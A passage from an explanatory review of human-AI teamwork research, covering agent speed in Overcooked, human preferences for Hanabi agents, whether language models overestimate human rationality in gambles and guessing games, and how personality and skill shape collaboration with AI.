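ratio = human-AI score / max(human-pair score, agent-pair score)

A ratio above 1 would mean that a person and an agent together did better than two people or two agents. The ratio was 0.13 with the fast agent and 0.75 with the slowed one.

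This nearly sixfold increase doesn't show whether the mixed teams delivered more soup once the speeds matched, because the denominator changed too. In the first study the best team was a pair of fast agents, while in the second, pairs of slowed agents scored about the same as pairs of people. Suppose, as an invented example, that two fast agents deliver five times as many soups as two people. A ratio of 0.13 then means that the mixed teams reached 65 percent of the human pairs' score. If the fast agents deliver seven times as many, the same ratio means 91 percent. With the slowed agent, the mixed teams reached about 75 percent. Roessling and colleagues conclude that matching the speeds did not improve aggregate team performance.

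The partners did divide the work differently. With the fast agent, people put more onions in the pot, plated more soup and delivered more of it than the agent did. The pair specialised more when the agent was slowed, with the agent contributing mainly onions and people doing more of the plating and delivery. A measure of how evenly the partners shared the work rose from 1.27 to 1.39, a medium to large difference (d = 0.73).

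One likely reason the faster agent does less of the work is that it trained only with a copy of itself that acted as often as it did. A person who pauses between key presses stands still for many frames in a row, which rarely happens in self-play. Roessling and colleagues name this unfamiliarity as a limitation of their design. Slowing the agent makes its partner's pace, relative to its own, closer to that in training, so the change in roles could come from the better match in timing or from the more familiar situations. They propose training agents with partners of many speeds, which would help to separate these explanations.

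Because the policy stayed the same, the agent's skills and conventions cannot explain the difference between the two studies. But each study recruited different people.

The second study also found a shortfall that average speed cannot explain. Pairs of people and pairs of slowed agents scored equally well, so neither kind of player was weaker, but mixed pairs scored a quarter less. Some of this loss may still come from timing, because matching the typical gap between actions does not ensure that both partners reach the pot at the right moment. The rest must come from different expectations about who does what, or from different ways of choosing.

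Other researchers try to remove differences in speed before the experiment begins. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) limited how often its agents could act in the human tests, to match human capability. Network delay is harder to remove. McDonald and Gonzalez (2026), in *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium*, point out that in many online experiments, including those on the original *Overcooked* platform, the game runs on a server and every step requires a round trip to it. Some of the delay that seems to come from the person may therefore come from the connection.

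### Scores and preferences in *Hanabi*

A good score does not guarantee that people want to work with an agent. *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2021) measured both scores and people's preferences. Twenty-nine people played three games with each of two agents, without being told which was which. One was trained by Other-Play, the method designed to avoid arbitrary conventions. The other, SmartBot, followed hand-written rules that include common human conventions. The researchers expected the learned agent to score higher and people to prefer it.

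Scores with the two agents did not differ significantly (p = .709), although with so few participants the study could have missed a moderate difference. Participants clearly favoured SmartBot on all seven questions about which agent was better, including which one they trusted, understood and found reliable. Three people had reached 24 of the 25 possible points in a game with the learned agent, yet all three gave the strongest possible preference for SmartBot. One of them had scored 70 points over three games with the learned agent and only 35 with SmartBot.

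One participant complained about the learned agent: "I gave him information and he just throws it away." Comments like this also made the question about mental effort hard to interpret, because some people found the agent undemanding only after giving up on working with it.

The 19 more experienced players rated the learned agent's teamwork much lower than the 10 novices did, while the two groups rated SmartBot about the same. Siu and colleagues suggest that experts decide by recognising familiar situations, and that an unpredictable partner makes this knowledge useless. More experienced players scored higher with SmartBot (r = .25), while the correlation with the learned agent was not significant (r = .19), but these two correlations are too close to support the explanation by themselves. A mismatch of conventions would produce the same pattern, since experts have more conventions to rely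 on.

*In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025), a larger study from the same laboratory, tested eight agents with 241 people. The correlation between a team's score and the person's rating of the teamwork was .35, but it fell to .20 when an agent that moved at random was excluded. At a correlation of .20, the score accounts for about 4 percent of the variation in ratings.

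Moves that looked irrational seem to have mattered more. Participants could press a button whenever their partner's last move seemed questionable. When they pressed it after the agent played a card, 43 percent of the time the agent could already have known that the card was unplayable. Agents that more often discarded cards they could have known were playable also had lower ratings. That comparison covers only seven agents, excluding the random one, so it cannot separate the effect of this habit from that of the agents' other differences.

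In the 2025 study, agents trained by off-belief learning, a method that limits what an agent infers from its partner's past moves, were among the best rated. This indicates that people don't simply prefer rule-based agents to learned ones, as the earlier study had suggested. The off-belief agents also scored very well when paired with copies of themselves, so a designer need not choose between skill and acceptance by people.

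The two studies report different results for the original pair, however. In 2025, Siu and colleagues described the ratings of SmartBot and the Other-Play agent as comparable and said this largely supported the earlier work, but that work had found a strong preference for SmartBot. The players' experience could explain the difference. Novices rated the two agents similarly in 2021, so a sample with fewer experts might show no clear preference.

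*Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (Attig, Wiebel-Herboth and colleagues, 2026) compared AI partners with human ones. Each of 94 students played two games of *Hanabi* with another person, two with a rule-based agent called Piers, and two with Rainbow, an agent that had learned the game by playing with Piers. On a scale from 1 to 6, the students rated the cooperativity of the human partner at 4.1, Piers at 3.7 and Rainbow at 2.4 (F(2,186) = 92.26, p < .001). They learned whether each partner was human or artificial before rating it, which may partly explain the small gap between the person and Piers, but not the larger gap between the two agents. Rainbow had trained only with Piers, and earlier research had found that agents trained with a single partner make more mistakes with others.

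### *Hanabi* tests based on human games

The 2019 finding that practice with a model cloned from human play helps also holds in *Hanabi*, at least with human proxies as partners. For *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) built these proxies from more than 100,000 two-player games played by members of an online *Hanabi* community. The table shows average scores with the proxies.

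| Agent | Average score |
|---|---|
| Off-belief learning, no human data | 21.04 |
| Best response to a clone trained on up to 1,858 human games | 19.41 |
| Other-Play, no human data | 13.91 |
| Self-play, no human data | 10.16 |

For comparison, the proxies averaged 22.76 with each other. The agent that practised with a clone scored nearly twice as much as the self-play agent, which repeats the result from *Overcooked* in a very different game. Off-belief learning scored even higher without training on any human play, so practice with a human model helped a lot in this test but wasn't necessary.

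Dizdarević and colleagues did not pair any of these agents with people, and they say that games with people would be the proper check on their proxies. The proxies represent players who all use the H-group family of conventions, so a high score shows only that an agent can work with such players.

### How much comes from conventions, decisions or speed?

*Hanabi* helps to answer this because the players take turns. A slow partner costs the team nothing, so speed cannot explain the failures there.

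The best evidence on conventions comes from *The Convention Gap* (Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari, 2026), which analysed games that 228 people had played with three rule-based agents for a 2017 study. Two of the agents, Full and Intentional, chose their hints by considering what the person would do in response. The third, Outer, gave informative hints without considering the person's response. For every card a person played, Fukushima and colleagues calculated the risk of failure from the literal information alone, as in Fukushima and Puphal's study.

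This literal risk was similar with all three agents, between 38 and 41 percent, but the cards failed 14.4 percent of the time with Full, 17.6 percent with Intentional and 34.4 percent with Outer. The difference between Outer and the other two remained when the researchers compared games played by the same people. Since people took similar risks with each agent, how often they succeeded depended on whether the agent's hints carried the extra meaning.

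The effect of missing that meaning can be seen in plays of cards that no hint had pointed to. Between human partners, these plays failed 22 percent of the time, although their literal risk was 69 percent. When people played such cards with an AI partner, they failed 84 percent of the time, more often than their literal risk of 72 percent. This is consistent with people reading signals that the agent had not sent, though some of these plays may have been gambles. The human pairs came from the same kind of online community as the proxies, so they also differed from the people who played with the AI in how many conventions they knew.

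Giving agents their partner's convention can remove part of the loss, but only if they can carry it out. Chirra and colleagues had language models write game-playing programs, then paired the programs with a bot that follows human conventions. Programs by Claude Sonnet 5 averaged 6.02 points with this bot. When the task included the first level of the H-group conventions, they averaged 12.79, though their score with copies of themselves fell from 16.80 to 11.47. The same change did not help GPT-5.6 Luna, whose programs then scored under 2 points even with copies.

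In *Overcooked* it is harder to tell how much of the loss comes from conventions and how much from speed. The single pot and the one-way traffic in the ring look like conventions, but much of the planner's loss seemed to come from speed. Roessling and colleagues provide the best numerical limit on the effect of speed. Their mixed teams still scored a quarter less than uniform ones after the speeds matched, so matching the average pace was not enough to close the gap, at least in that kitchen and with that agent.

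The part due to people's ways of deciding is the least certain, because none of these experiments measured how the participants make decisions. In the *Hanabi* games, it may show up in people's choice to play a card at all, more than in which card they played. With Outer, the card with the lowest literal risk in their hand would have failed 35.8 percent of the time, no less often than the cards they chose. They could have given a hint or discarded instead, but they kept making risky plays, and a third failed card ended 57 percent of the games that people played with the three agents. They may have been comfortable with the risk, or they may have trusted that a hint meant "play this card", in which case they had the wrong model of their partner.

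## Do language models also expect people to be more rational than they are?

A cooking agent trained by self-play learns by playing with copies of itself, not with people. A language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, first learns to predict the next word in a vast collection of text. People wrote most of that text, and much of it describes people who misjudge, hesitate or settle for less. In a second stage, called post-training, developers adjust the model so that it gives answers people approve of. Neither stage has to involve playing games with copies of the model. So if a language model overestimates how rational people are, the reason is probably different from the one in *Overcooked*.

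### Predicting choices between gambles

Suppose one gambling machine pays $5 for certain and another pays $10 with probability 0.6 and nothing otherwise. The second pays $6 on average, so an expected-value maximiser picks it, but a person might well prefer the sure $5. In *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational Than We Really Are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) asked five language models to predict such choices. They used 9,831 problems from an existing dataset, each answered by at least 15 people, and compared the models' predictions with the share of answers that went to each machine.

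One prompt told the model to reply only with a letter. Another told it to think step by step before answering (chain-of-thought prompting). The table shows how strongly the predictions correlated with expected value and with people's choices, which themselves correlated with expected value at 0.48.

| Model | Expected value: letter only | Expected value: step by step | People's choices: letter only | People's choices: step by step |
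|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.18 | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.46 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.34 | 0.80 | 0.53 | 0.62 |
| Claude 3 Opus | not run | 0.76 | not run | 0.58 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.41 | 0.93 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| GPT-4o | 0.28 | 0.94 | 0.48 | 0.61 |

With step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4o's predictions of people's choices almost duplicated the expected-value rule. Without it, the predictions followed the rule less closely than people's actual choices do, and still did not describe those choices well. Liu and colleagues fitted 18 theories of human choice to GPT-4 Turbo's letter-only answers. Under the best-fitting theory, GPT-4 Turbo mostly predicted roughly rational choices, but in a minority of cases it predicted as if the probabilities made no difference.

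Reasoning also brought every model's predictions somewhat closer to people's choices, but it made the predictions depend almost entirely on expected value. People's choices correlate with expected value at 0.48, and careless answers at a constant rate can't fully explain this. If people picked the better machine 70 percent of the time in every problem, their choices would still correlate almost perfectly with expected value. The share actually varies from problem to problem, for instance because the two averages are close or because one payoff is certain, and the reasoned predictions miss much of this variation. Asking GPT-4o what percentage of people would choose each machine did not help much. Its reasoned answers then correlated at 0.85 with expected value and 0.58 with people's choices.

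The prompt's wording may have contributed to the effect. It described the person as choosing "with the goal of maximizing the amount of dollars received", and a model that takes this literally will calculate expected values. The letter-only prompt contained the same words, so they cannot produce the effect by themselves, but a model that reasons step by step has more opportunity to apply them. Testing a prompt without the goal would show how much of the expectation comes from the model.

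The predictions also depended on who was choosing. When Liu and colleagues gave the person an age and a sex, GPT-4o's reasoned predictions correlated with expected value at 0.96 to 0.97. When they replaced the person with a monkey, the correlation fell to 0.87, while the correlation with real human choices rose from about 0.54 to 0.63. GPT-4o's predictions for a monkey thus fitted people better than its predictions for people did. (One appendix table lists 0.54 instead of 0.94 for the main GPT-4o result. This looks like a copying error, because its first two entries are identical to those in the table for human choices.)

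### Inferring preferences from choices

Liu and colleagues also ran the task in reverse, asking the model to judge what someone's choice revealed about that person's preferences. They adapted the task from a 2017 experiment by the psychologist Alan Jern and colleagues, in which people ranked 47 choices between bags of candy by how strongly each suggested that the chooser liked a certain candy. For example, taking one black candy instead of a bag of four others suggests a strong liking for black candy, while taking the only bag on offer suggests nothing about what the chooser likes.

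Psychologists model this inference in two steps. They first assume that a person chooses option *j* with probability

*p*(*j*) = exp(*U*ⱼ) / Σₖ exp(*U*ₖ)

where *U*ⱼ is the total value to that person of the items in option *j*, and the sum covers all the options. This assumption is called noisy rationality, because better options are more likely but not certain. Bayes' rule then works backwards from the choice to the values.

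Suppose two ordinary candies are worth 1 each, and the black candy is worth either 1 or 3, with equal probability. If it is worth 1, the probability that a person picks it over the bag of two ordinary candies is *e*¹/(*e*¹ + *e*²), or 0.27. If it is worth 3, the probability is 0.73. Seeing someone pick it therefore raises the probability that it is worth 3 from 0.5 to 0.73. If the black candy had been the only option, the person would have taken it whatever its value, and that probability would have stayed at 0.5.

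People's rankings of the 47 choices correlated at 0.98 with rankings from rational models of this type. When GPT-4o reasoned before answering, it interpreted the choices almost exactly as people did, and its rankings correlated at 0.97 with theirs. That correlation fell to 0.87 when the items were electric shocks instead of candies. When GPT-4o answered without reasoning, the correlation was 0.65 for candies and 0.51 for shocks.

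This is weaker evidence of a mistake than the gamble results. Liu and colleagues compared the rankings with people's rankings and with theory, but not with the choosers' real preferences, so both people and GPT-4o may have been right. The rational models also allow for error, since they give even the worse option some chance of being chosen. The method would mislead an observer if a choice had little to do with preference, for example if a cook picked up a plate because it was the nearest object and the observer inferred a plan to serve the soup.

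Liu and colleagues use the match to explain why language models can seem so human. People judge a model's behaviour against what they expect of others, and they expect others to be fairly rational. The comparison is incomplete because nobody in the study predicted other people's gambles. In earlier research that the paper cites, people did make such predictions, and they expected others to be less affected by risk than they are.

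### Possible causes

One explanation is that editing removes mistakes and faulty logic from books, articles and blog posts, so a model trained on this text may learn about people who are more orderly than real ones. Liu and colleagues suggest this but did not test it. Testing it would require comparing models trained on edited and unedited text.

The same models gave different predictions with and without reasoning, which is direct evidence that reasoning has an effect. But a model may reason even when the prompt tells it not to. In *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) found that 29 open-weight (downloadable) models answered at length a third of the time after being told to show no working. For a stricter comparison, the researchers began the answer for the model and cut the answer off after a few words.

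Liu and colleagues had only asked the models to answer with a single letter, and some may have reasoned anyway. That would make the true effect of reasoning larger than the one they measured, so it cannot explain GPT-4o's jump from 0.28 to 0.94. Ariel and colleagues add that users can no longer switch off reasoning in flagship models, which makes the step-by-step results more relevant to current systems.

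Reasoning can sometimes make a model's answers more like people's. In *Evaluating Language Models' Evaluations of Games* (2025), people and models estimated what a player could expect to earn from various games. Step-by-step reasoning moved the models' estimates closer to both the game-theoretic answer and people's estimates. People gave considered judgements in that task, as in the candy task, whereas the data on gambles showed what they actually chose. Reasoning seems to help little with simulating everyday behaviour. *OmniSimulator* (2026) compared Qwen3 models with and without built-in reasoning at simulating users from long records of their past behaviour. Reasoning brought little or no consistent improvement, and it often consisted of generic justifications.

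Models might also learn to assume that people are rational through post-training, because people themselves tend to assume this. Raters who expect others to behave sensibly may prefer answers that describe others that way. GPT-4o's inferences closely match people's, which fits this explanation, but the match could equally come from the pretraining text.

Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, tested the effect of post-training by comparing 120 open-weight models with their base models, the versions that existed before post-training. The models predicted 10,050 decisions people made in games with several rounds, including bargaining, price negotiation and the prisoner's dilemma. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect.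 The researchers recorded the probability each model gave to each possible answer, without letting it reason first. They repeated the test with one-shot games and choices between lotteries. The table counts the comparisons in which each version's predictions correlated better with people's choices.

| Task | Base model better | Post-trained model better |
|---|---|---|
| Games with several rounds | 213 | 22 |
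| One-shot games | 14 | 57 |
| Choices between lotteries | 28 | 62 |

In the one-shot games, post-trained models' predictions were closer to the Nash equilibrium than base models' were, with an average correlation of 0.41 compared with 0.28. Post-training therefore seems to move predictions towards textbook theory. This made them more accurate in these games because people's choices also followed the equilibrium fairly well, with a correlation of 0.62. Post-trained models also did better in the first round of multi-round bargaining, by 61 comparisons to 32, but base models did better from the second round on, by 82 to 4. Shapira and colleagues suggest that post-trained models miss how people react to what has already happened, for instance by retaliating or returning a favour.

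Post-training is unlikely to have caused what Liu and colleagues found, because it improved models' predictions of people in the lottery study, which used a very similar task. The two studies are compatible if models overestimate people's rationality mainly when the models reason, which Shapira and colleagues did not let them do.

Their word for the effect, "normative", also covers both rational behaviour and behaviour that people approve of, which can conflict. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, the equilibrium is to defect, but most people would praise cooperation. The comparison with the equilibrium comes from the one-shot games, so the post-trained models may have expected people in the longer games to be too nice instead of too rational. The counts in the table also overstate the independent evidence. Qwen models supplied 97 of the 235 comparisons for games with several rounds,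 though the pattern was the same in the other large model families.

### Do models lose the guessing game by playing too cleverly?

In the guessing game, a player who overestimates the other players picks too low a number. Alekseenko and colleagues had five language models play 16 versions of the game from earlier experiments with people, and collected 50 answers from each model in each version. Each prompt described the opponents, for example as first-year economics students. The models usually picked lower numbers than the people in the original experiments. The researchers concluded that models assume their opponents are more sophisticated than human players assume theirs are. HSE University's press release, *AI Overestimates How Smart People Are, According to HSE Economists*, goes further and states that models often play "too smart" and lose.

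The winning number is below the human average, so a model can guess below that average without expecting people to be more rational than they are. In Nagel's game with the fraction 2/3, the average guess was 36.73, and a student who guessed that number would have missed the winning number by about 12. The table compares the models' average guesses with the winning number in the four 18-player games for which Alekseenko and colleagues list the human average, starting with Nagel's two. It ignores the small effect of the model's own guess on the group's average.

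| Opponents and fraction | Human average | Winning number | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students of various faculties, 1/2 | 27.05 | 13.5 | 12.72 | 20.42 | 19.58 | 9.17 | 2.00 |
| Students of various faculties, 2/3 | 36.73 | 24.5 | 16.22 | 22.01 | 22.24 | 14.86 | 2.80 |
| First-year economics students, 2/3 | 29.31 | 19.5 | 20.56 | 26.10 | 23.74 | 23.32 | 15.94 |
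| Conference audience, 2/3 | 18.98 | 12.7 | 15.34 | 20.52 | 21.58 | 7.38 | 0.72 |

The headline fits only Llama, whose average was too low in all four games and far too low in three. Nine of the other models' 16 averages were too high and seven were too low. Claude came within 3 points of the winning number in three games, and GPT-4o did so in one. These averages can't show how often a model would have won, because a model's answers vary and a winner has to be closer than everyone else in a particular group. But they don't support a general claim that models lose by overestimating how rational people are.

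The press release also states that models chose numbers close to 0 against game theorists at conferences, and that such numbers typically win there. But only Llama's average was close to 0, and the winning number was about 12.7.

If a model's guess is its best response to the average it expects from the group, dividing the guess by the game's fraction gives that average. In Nagel's games, the students' real averages were 27 when the fraction was 1/2 and 37 when it was 2/3. Llama's guesses imply an average of about 4 in both games, which severely overestimates the students' reasoning. GPT-4o's guesses imply averages of 41 and 33. Its guess stayed close to 22 in both games, although the winning number almost doubled. GPT-4o may have been giving a familiar answer instead of responding to an expectation, since two steps of reasoning produce 22 when the fraction is 2/3.

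The prompt makes it even harder to infer what the models expected. It described each model as a member of the same group as its opponents, with the same skills, knowledge and intelligence. A model could reasonably take this as an instruction to answer as a typical student would, rather than to pick the number most likely to beat typical students.

All five models guessed higher against opponents described as having low scores on the Cognitive Reflection Test than against those described as having high scores. People with low scores also guess higher than people with high scores. With the fraction 2/3, Claude averaged 27.88 against the low scorers and 8.48 against the high scorers. Gemini's average fell from 24.92 to 0.38 and Llama's from 23.10 to 0.46. These last two drops look too large, because even the conference audience averaged 18.98, and people who do well on a short reflection test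 are unlikely to average close to 0.

The models' reasoning also had gaps. In the two-player version, a player who chooses 0 cannot lose, but none of the 500 answers explained this, according to the classification the researchers had GPT-4o do. Against economics students, the models' choices in this version averaged between 18.66 and 25.96. "Too smart" is a poor description of the models because they overlooked the safe choice.

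The results also varied with the prompt's wording and the model's size. Paraphrasing the prompt for Nagel's game with 2/3 raised GPT-4o mini's average guess from 22.24 to 33.52. Among Llama models playing the same game, the average fell from 53.00 for the smallest to 17.66 for the largest, so the smallest model guessed far above the winning number and the largest guessed below it.

### Human and AI opponents

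A simpler prompt gives clearer evidence of what models expect from people. In *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans*, Kim (2025) had 28 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google play the game with the fraction 2/3. Kim told each model in one prompt that its opponents were humans, in another that they were other AI models, and in a third that they were "AI models like you". Kim never told the models to share their human opponents' abilities. Kim asked for step-by-step reasoning in all three prompts and collected 50 answers per model for each.

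Twenty-one models distinguished between human and AI opponents. Their median guess was 20 against humans and 0 against AI models, whether or not the prompt added "like you". GPT-5's median was 21.8 against humans and 0 against AI models with either wording. Claude Sonnet 4.5's was 20 against humans, 9 against AI models and 7.5 against AI models "like you". Most of the other seven were older or smaller models, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo, which had a median of 50 against every type of opponent.

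A guess of 20 is reasonable against people. It would have been close to the winning number with the first-year economics students, a little low with Nagel's students and too high with the conference audience. A model that treated people as perfect reasoners would have guessed 0, and only one of the 28 models, GPT-4.1 nano, had a median guess of 0.

Guessing 0 against other AI models was less accurate. Kim lists each of the 28 models' average guess against AI opponents, and the mean of these is about 8.6. If the models had all played each other, the winning number would have been near 6, so those that guessed 0 overestimated their AI opponents.

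Kim calls this ability to distinguish opponents "self-awareness", but makes clear that the term means a functional ability and not consciousness. The label is doubtful even in that limited sense, because someone who guesses lower against chess masters than against children needs only beliefs about those opponents, not awareness of himself.

A difference between "AI models" and "AI models like you" would be better evidence, but Kim's definition does not require one. The median guess was the same for both in most of the 21 models, and lower with "like you" in only eight. The average guess was lower with "like you" in 20 of the 21, but usually only slightly. The added words may simply have suggested more capable opponents, and Kim acknowledges that the results could depend on the phrasing.

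Kim also interprets the gap as a strong prior belief that people are worse at strategic reasoning, and warns that models may discount what people contribute to joint work. In this game, though, most people stop after a step or two of reasoning, so a higher guess against them is correct. The experiment involved no joint work, and a model that accurately predicts how people play a number game would not necessarily ignore a colleague's advice.

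Kim's models reasoned step by step, as GPT-4o did with the gambles, but they still allowed for human limits. They may have done so because researchers have written about this game for decades, so a model can recall how people usually play it. An arbitrary pair of gambles has no typical result to recall, and expected value is easy to calculate. Neither study tested this explanation, but if it is right, a model's expectations of people depend on how well its training text covers the situation.

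### How rationally the models themselves choose

Unlike a self-play agent, a language model can choose one way and predict that its partner will choose another. In the gamble study, however, GPT-4o's own choices were similar to its predictions. When it reasoned before choosing for itself, its choices correlated with expected value at 0.93.

Other tests give a more mixed picture of models' own choices. In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) tested models from the GPT-4, Claude 3 and Gemini 1.5 generation, and older ones, on questions that psychologists had designed to expose human biases. One pair of questions dates from 1979. In the first, a person receives $1,000 and then chooses between another $500 for certain and an even chance of another $1,000. In the second, the person receives $2,000 and then chooses between losing $500 for certain and an even chance of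 losing $1,000. Both questions offer the same choice between $1,500 for certain and an even chance of $1,000 or $2,000, but most people take the certain amount in the first and the gamble in the second.

More advanced models answered preference questions like these more like people do. Claude 2 gave the typical human answer to one of six, and Claude 3 Opus gave it to four. More advanced models also became more rational on questions about probability and evidence. Gemini 1.0 Pro answered two of ten correctly, and Gemini 1.5 Pro answered all ten correctly. Bini and colleagues suggest that post-training on human feedback made the preference answers more human and that more data and computing power made the other answers more rational, but they tested neither idea. Some of their questions are famous, so a model may also have learned the typical human answer from its training text.

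The way models play games doesn't fit a single scale of rationality either. According to *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026), language models choose closer to the equilibrium than people do in guessing games, but also cooperate more in versions of the prisoner's dilemma and divide money more fairly. These differences have persisted across model generations and prompting methods. The literature review in *Communication Enhances LLMs' Stability in Strategic Thinking* (2026) describes models that rely on heuristics in complex games, though not always the ones people use.

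### Tests on 2026 models

Liu, Alekseenko, Kim and their colleagues tested only models from 2025 or earlier, and GPT-4o, which produced the correlation of 0.94, dates from 2024. In *BehaviorBench*, Huang, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, both released in July 2026. In one task, the models played the guessing game with the fraction 2/3 against the recorded choices of people on an online platform for economic games.

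| Model | Sessions won |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 17% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 16% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 11% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 10% |
| GPT-5.4 | 8% |

Whether 17 percent is a good result depends on group size, since an average player wins one session in five in a group of five and one in twenty in a group of twenty. The differences between models are easier to interpret. GPT-4.1 won more often than the other three GPT models, although it is older and has no built-in reasoning. With 1,000 test cases, a gap between 17 and 8 percent is too large to be chance. GPT-4.1's lead is consistent with the press release's claim about earlier models, that longer reasoning led to guesses that were too low for human opponents. The win rates alone cannot confirm this explanation, because a losing guess may also have been too high.

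Huang and colleagues also asked the models to predict people's choices directly. Claude Opus 5 was the most accurate at predicting a person's next round in an economic game from their earlier rounds, with an average error of 17.7 points on a scale from 0 to 100. This average error doesn't show whether the model expected people to be more rational than they are.

A second comparison, averaged over nine tasks that included personality questionnaires as well as games, points to a different error. Claude Opus 5's average prediction was about a quarter of a standard deviation from the human average, closer than that of any other model compared, but its predictions varied only 53 percent as much as people's answers did. A partner model with this error would work for an average person but fail with people who are unusually cautious, quick or stubborn, even if it did not overestimate anyone's rationality.

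## How do human partners differ, and how do they adapt to an AI?

A partner model that fits only the average person will cause problems if differences between people strongly affect what they achieve with an AI. People also have expectations of the AI and revise them as they work with it, so each side's behaviour depends on its model of the other.

### Decision style and related traits

Experiments that link people's decision styles or attitudes to risk to the results of human-AI teams are hard to find. *Determinants of LLM-assisted Decision-Making* (2024), a framework of factors that may affect decisions made with a language model, lists three decision styles: maximisers, satisficers and "minimisers", who judge options by a single criterion and stop searching even sooner than satisficers. The framework draws on research into how people search for and compare options. When working with an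 AI, a satisficer might take its first acceptable suggestion, while a maximiser might keep asking for alternatives.

Need for cognition, a person's willingness to do demanding thinking that nobody requires, is the trait closest to decision style that has some evidence behind it. According to the research review in *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024), people with a high need for cognition make better decisions with AI support than people with a low need. They also benefit more from designs that make them think, such as an AI that explains the evidence without recommending an answer. Need for cognition overlaps with a calculating decision style, but a person can enjoy thinking hard and still stop at the first good option.

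### Pairing personalities

Experiments on personality are larger. *Personality pairing improves human–AI collaboration* (Ju and Aral, 2025) reports an experiment in which 1,258 people each spent 40 minutes making display ads for a think tank with an agent based on GPT-4o. Each person and their agent could both edit the ads and chat about them, but only the person could submit them. A short questionnaire measured each person's "Big Five" traits, which are openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. The agent's prompt called for a high or low level of each trait, chosen at random. A separate group of 1,168 people then rated the 7,266 ads.

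Suppose *T* is a person's extraversion, scaled from 0 to 1. In the statistical model, switching the agent from low to high conscientiousness changes ad quality by

*a* + *b* × *T*

once the other traits are taken into account. If *b* is 0, a conscientious agent has the same effect on everyone, so *b* measures the effect of the pairing. The table shows the three largest pairing effects, in standard deviations of rated quality.

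| Person's trait | Agent's trait | Pairing effect |
|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | Conscientiousness | −0.39 |
| Conscientiousness | Agreeableness | −0.29 |
| Neuroticism | Conscientiousness | −0.26 |

These figures compare people at opposite ends of the scale. For two people half the scale apart, the largest effect would be roughly 0.2 standard deviations, which is small but could matter to an advertiser. Ju and Aral estimate that the full 0.39 would change how often people click on an ad by about 2.7 percent. They calculated this by multiplying the pairing effect by the association between text quality and clicks in a separate field test, and did not observe the change directly.

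No simple rule predicts which pairings work. Conscientious people produced better text and images with a conscientious agent, which suggests pairing people with similar agents, but open people also wrote better text with a conscientious agent. In chat logs from the three worst pairings, the agent questioned its partner slightly less and took direction slightly more than an agent with the opposite prompt. An agent that gives in too easily may therefore contribute to the poor results. The prompts changed the agents' messages only a little (d = 0.12 to 0.17), and Ju and Aral expect the exact effects to depend on the model.

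The pairings had less influence on how people rated the teamwork. None of the pairing effects on a 35-question teamwork survey remained significant after correction for the number of tests. People's own traits did predict their answers, with conscientious and agreeable people reporting better teamwork.

Personality may matter more when an agent is adaptive. *Understanding Engagement and Intrusiveness in Assistive Human-Robot Interaction Using Individual Traits* (2026) compared an adaptive robot with one that only reacted, in a simulated hospital with 32 people. More neurotic people found the robots more intrusive, and openness was related to how efficiently people worked with them. Differences in how long people interacted and how they communicated were more apparent with the adaptive robot. The sample was small, so the estimates for individual traits are uncertain.

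### Skill alone and skill with an AI

People who do well alone do not always do best with an AI. Riedl and Weidmann (2026), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, analysed ChatBench, an existing dataset in which 667 people answered multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then while chatting with GPT-4o or the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B. They separately estimated each person's ability when working alone and when working with the AI, adjusting for question difficulty.

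The two abilities correlated at 0.34, so each accounts for about 12 percent of the variation in the other. The two may be more closely related than this suggests, because most people had answered only three questions alone. Among those who had answered six, which allows a more precise estimate, the correlation was 0.64, still well below 1. Working with an AI also reduced the differences between people by about 59 percent, because the weakest gained most and the strongest had little room to improve.

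Riedl and Weidmann then used language models to score each person's messages to the AI for theory of mind, looking for signs that the person was considering what the AI knew and adapting the request to it. People with higher scores did better with the AI, but their advantage when working alone was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. When a person's score rose from one question to the next, the AI's replies also tended to be better.

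The relationship is modest. The theory-of-mind score correlated at 0.22 with the part of collaborative ability that ability alone could not predict, accounting for about 5 percent of the variation. The measure is also open to question, because someone can write a clear request, which usually gets a better reply, without thinking about what the AI knows. Controlling for length, readability and spelling did not weaken the relationship, but Riedl and Weidmann accept that general prompt-writing skill could still explain it.

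They also found no sign that some people did better on harder questions than their overall abilities would predict. One interpretation they offer is that only the human was adapting, since two partners modelling each other should produce more of these individual patterns. This evidence is indirect, and their test could have missed small effects.

### Who leads and who gives way?

When two cooks head for the same counter, people disagree about which one should give way. In *Towards Real-time Adaptation of Embodied Agent in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2024), 32 volunteers judged an agent that sometimes changed its own plan and sometimes told the human to change theirs. They found its suggestions reasonable in nearly 75 percent of the situations. In the others, they disagreed about how much effort each plan would take and whether the agent or the human should adapt. In *Human Leading or Following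 Preferences* (2024), Noormohammadi-Asl, Fan and colleagues describe a robot that took account of a person's wish to lead, along with their performance, when it divided up the tasks.

Many people want some control over an AI partner, even when it brings no extra points. In *Controllable Complementarity* (2025), 116 people played *Overcooked* with partners whose behaviour they could set, partners with fixed settings and partners with hidden settings. After adjusting for the kitchen, the settings and the scores, the researchers estimated that in every kitchen most people would choose the controllable partner.

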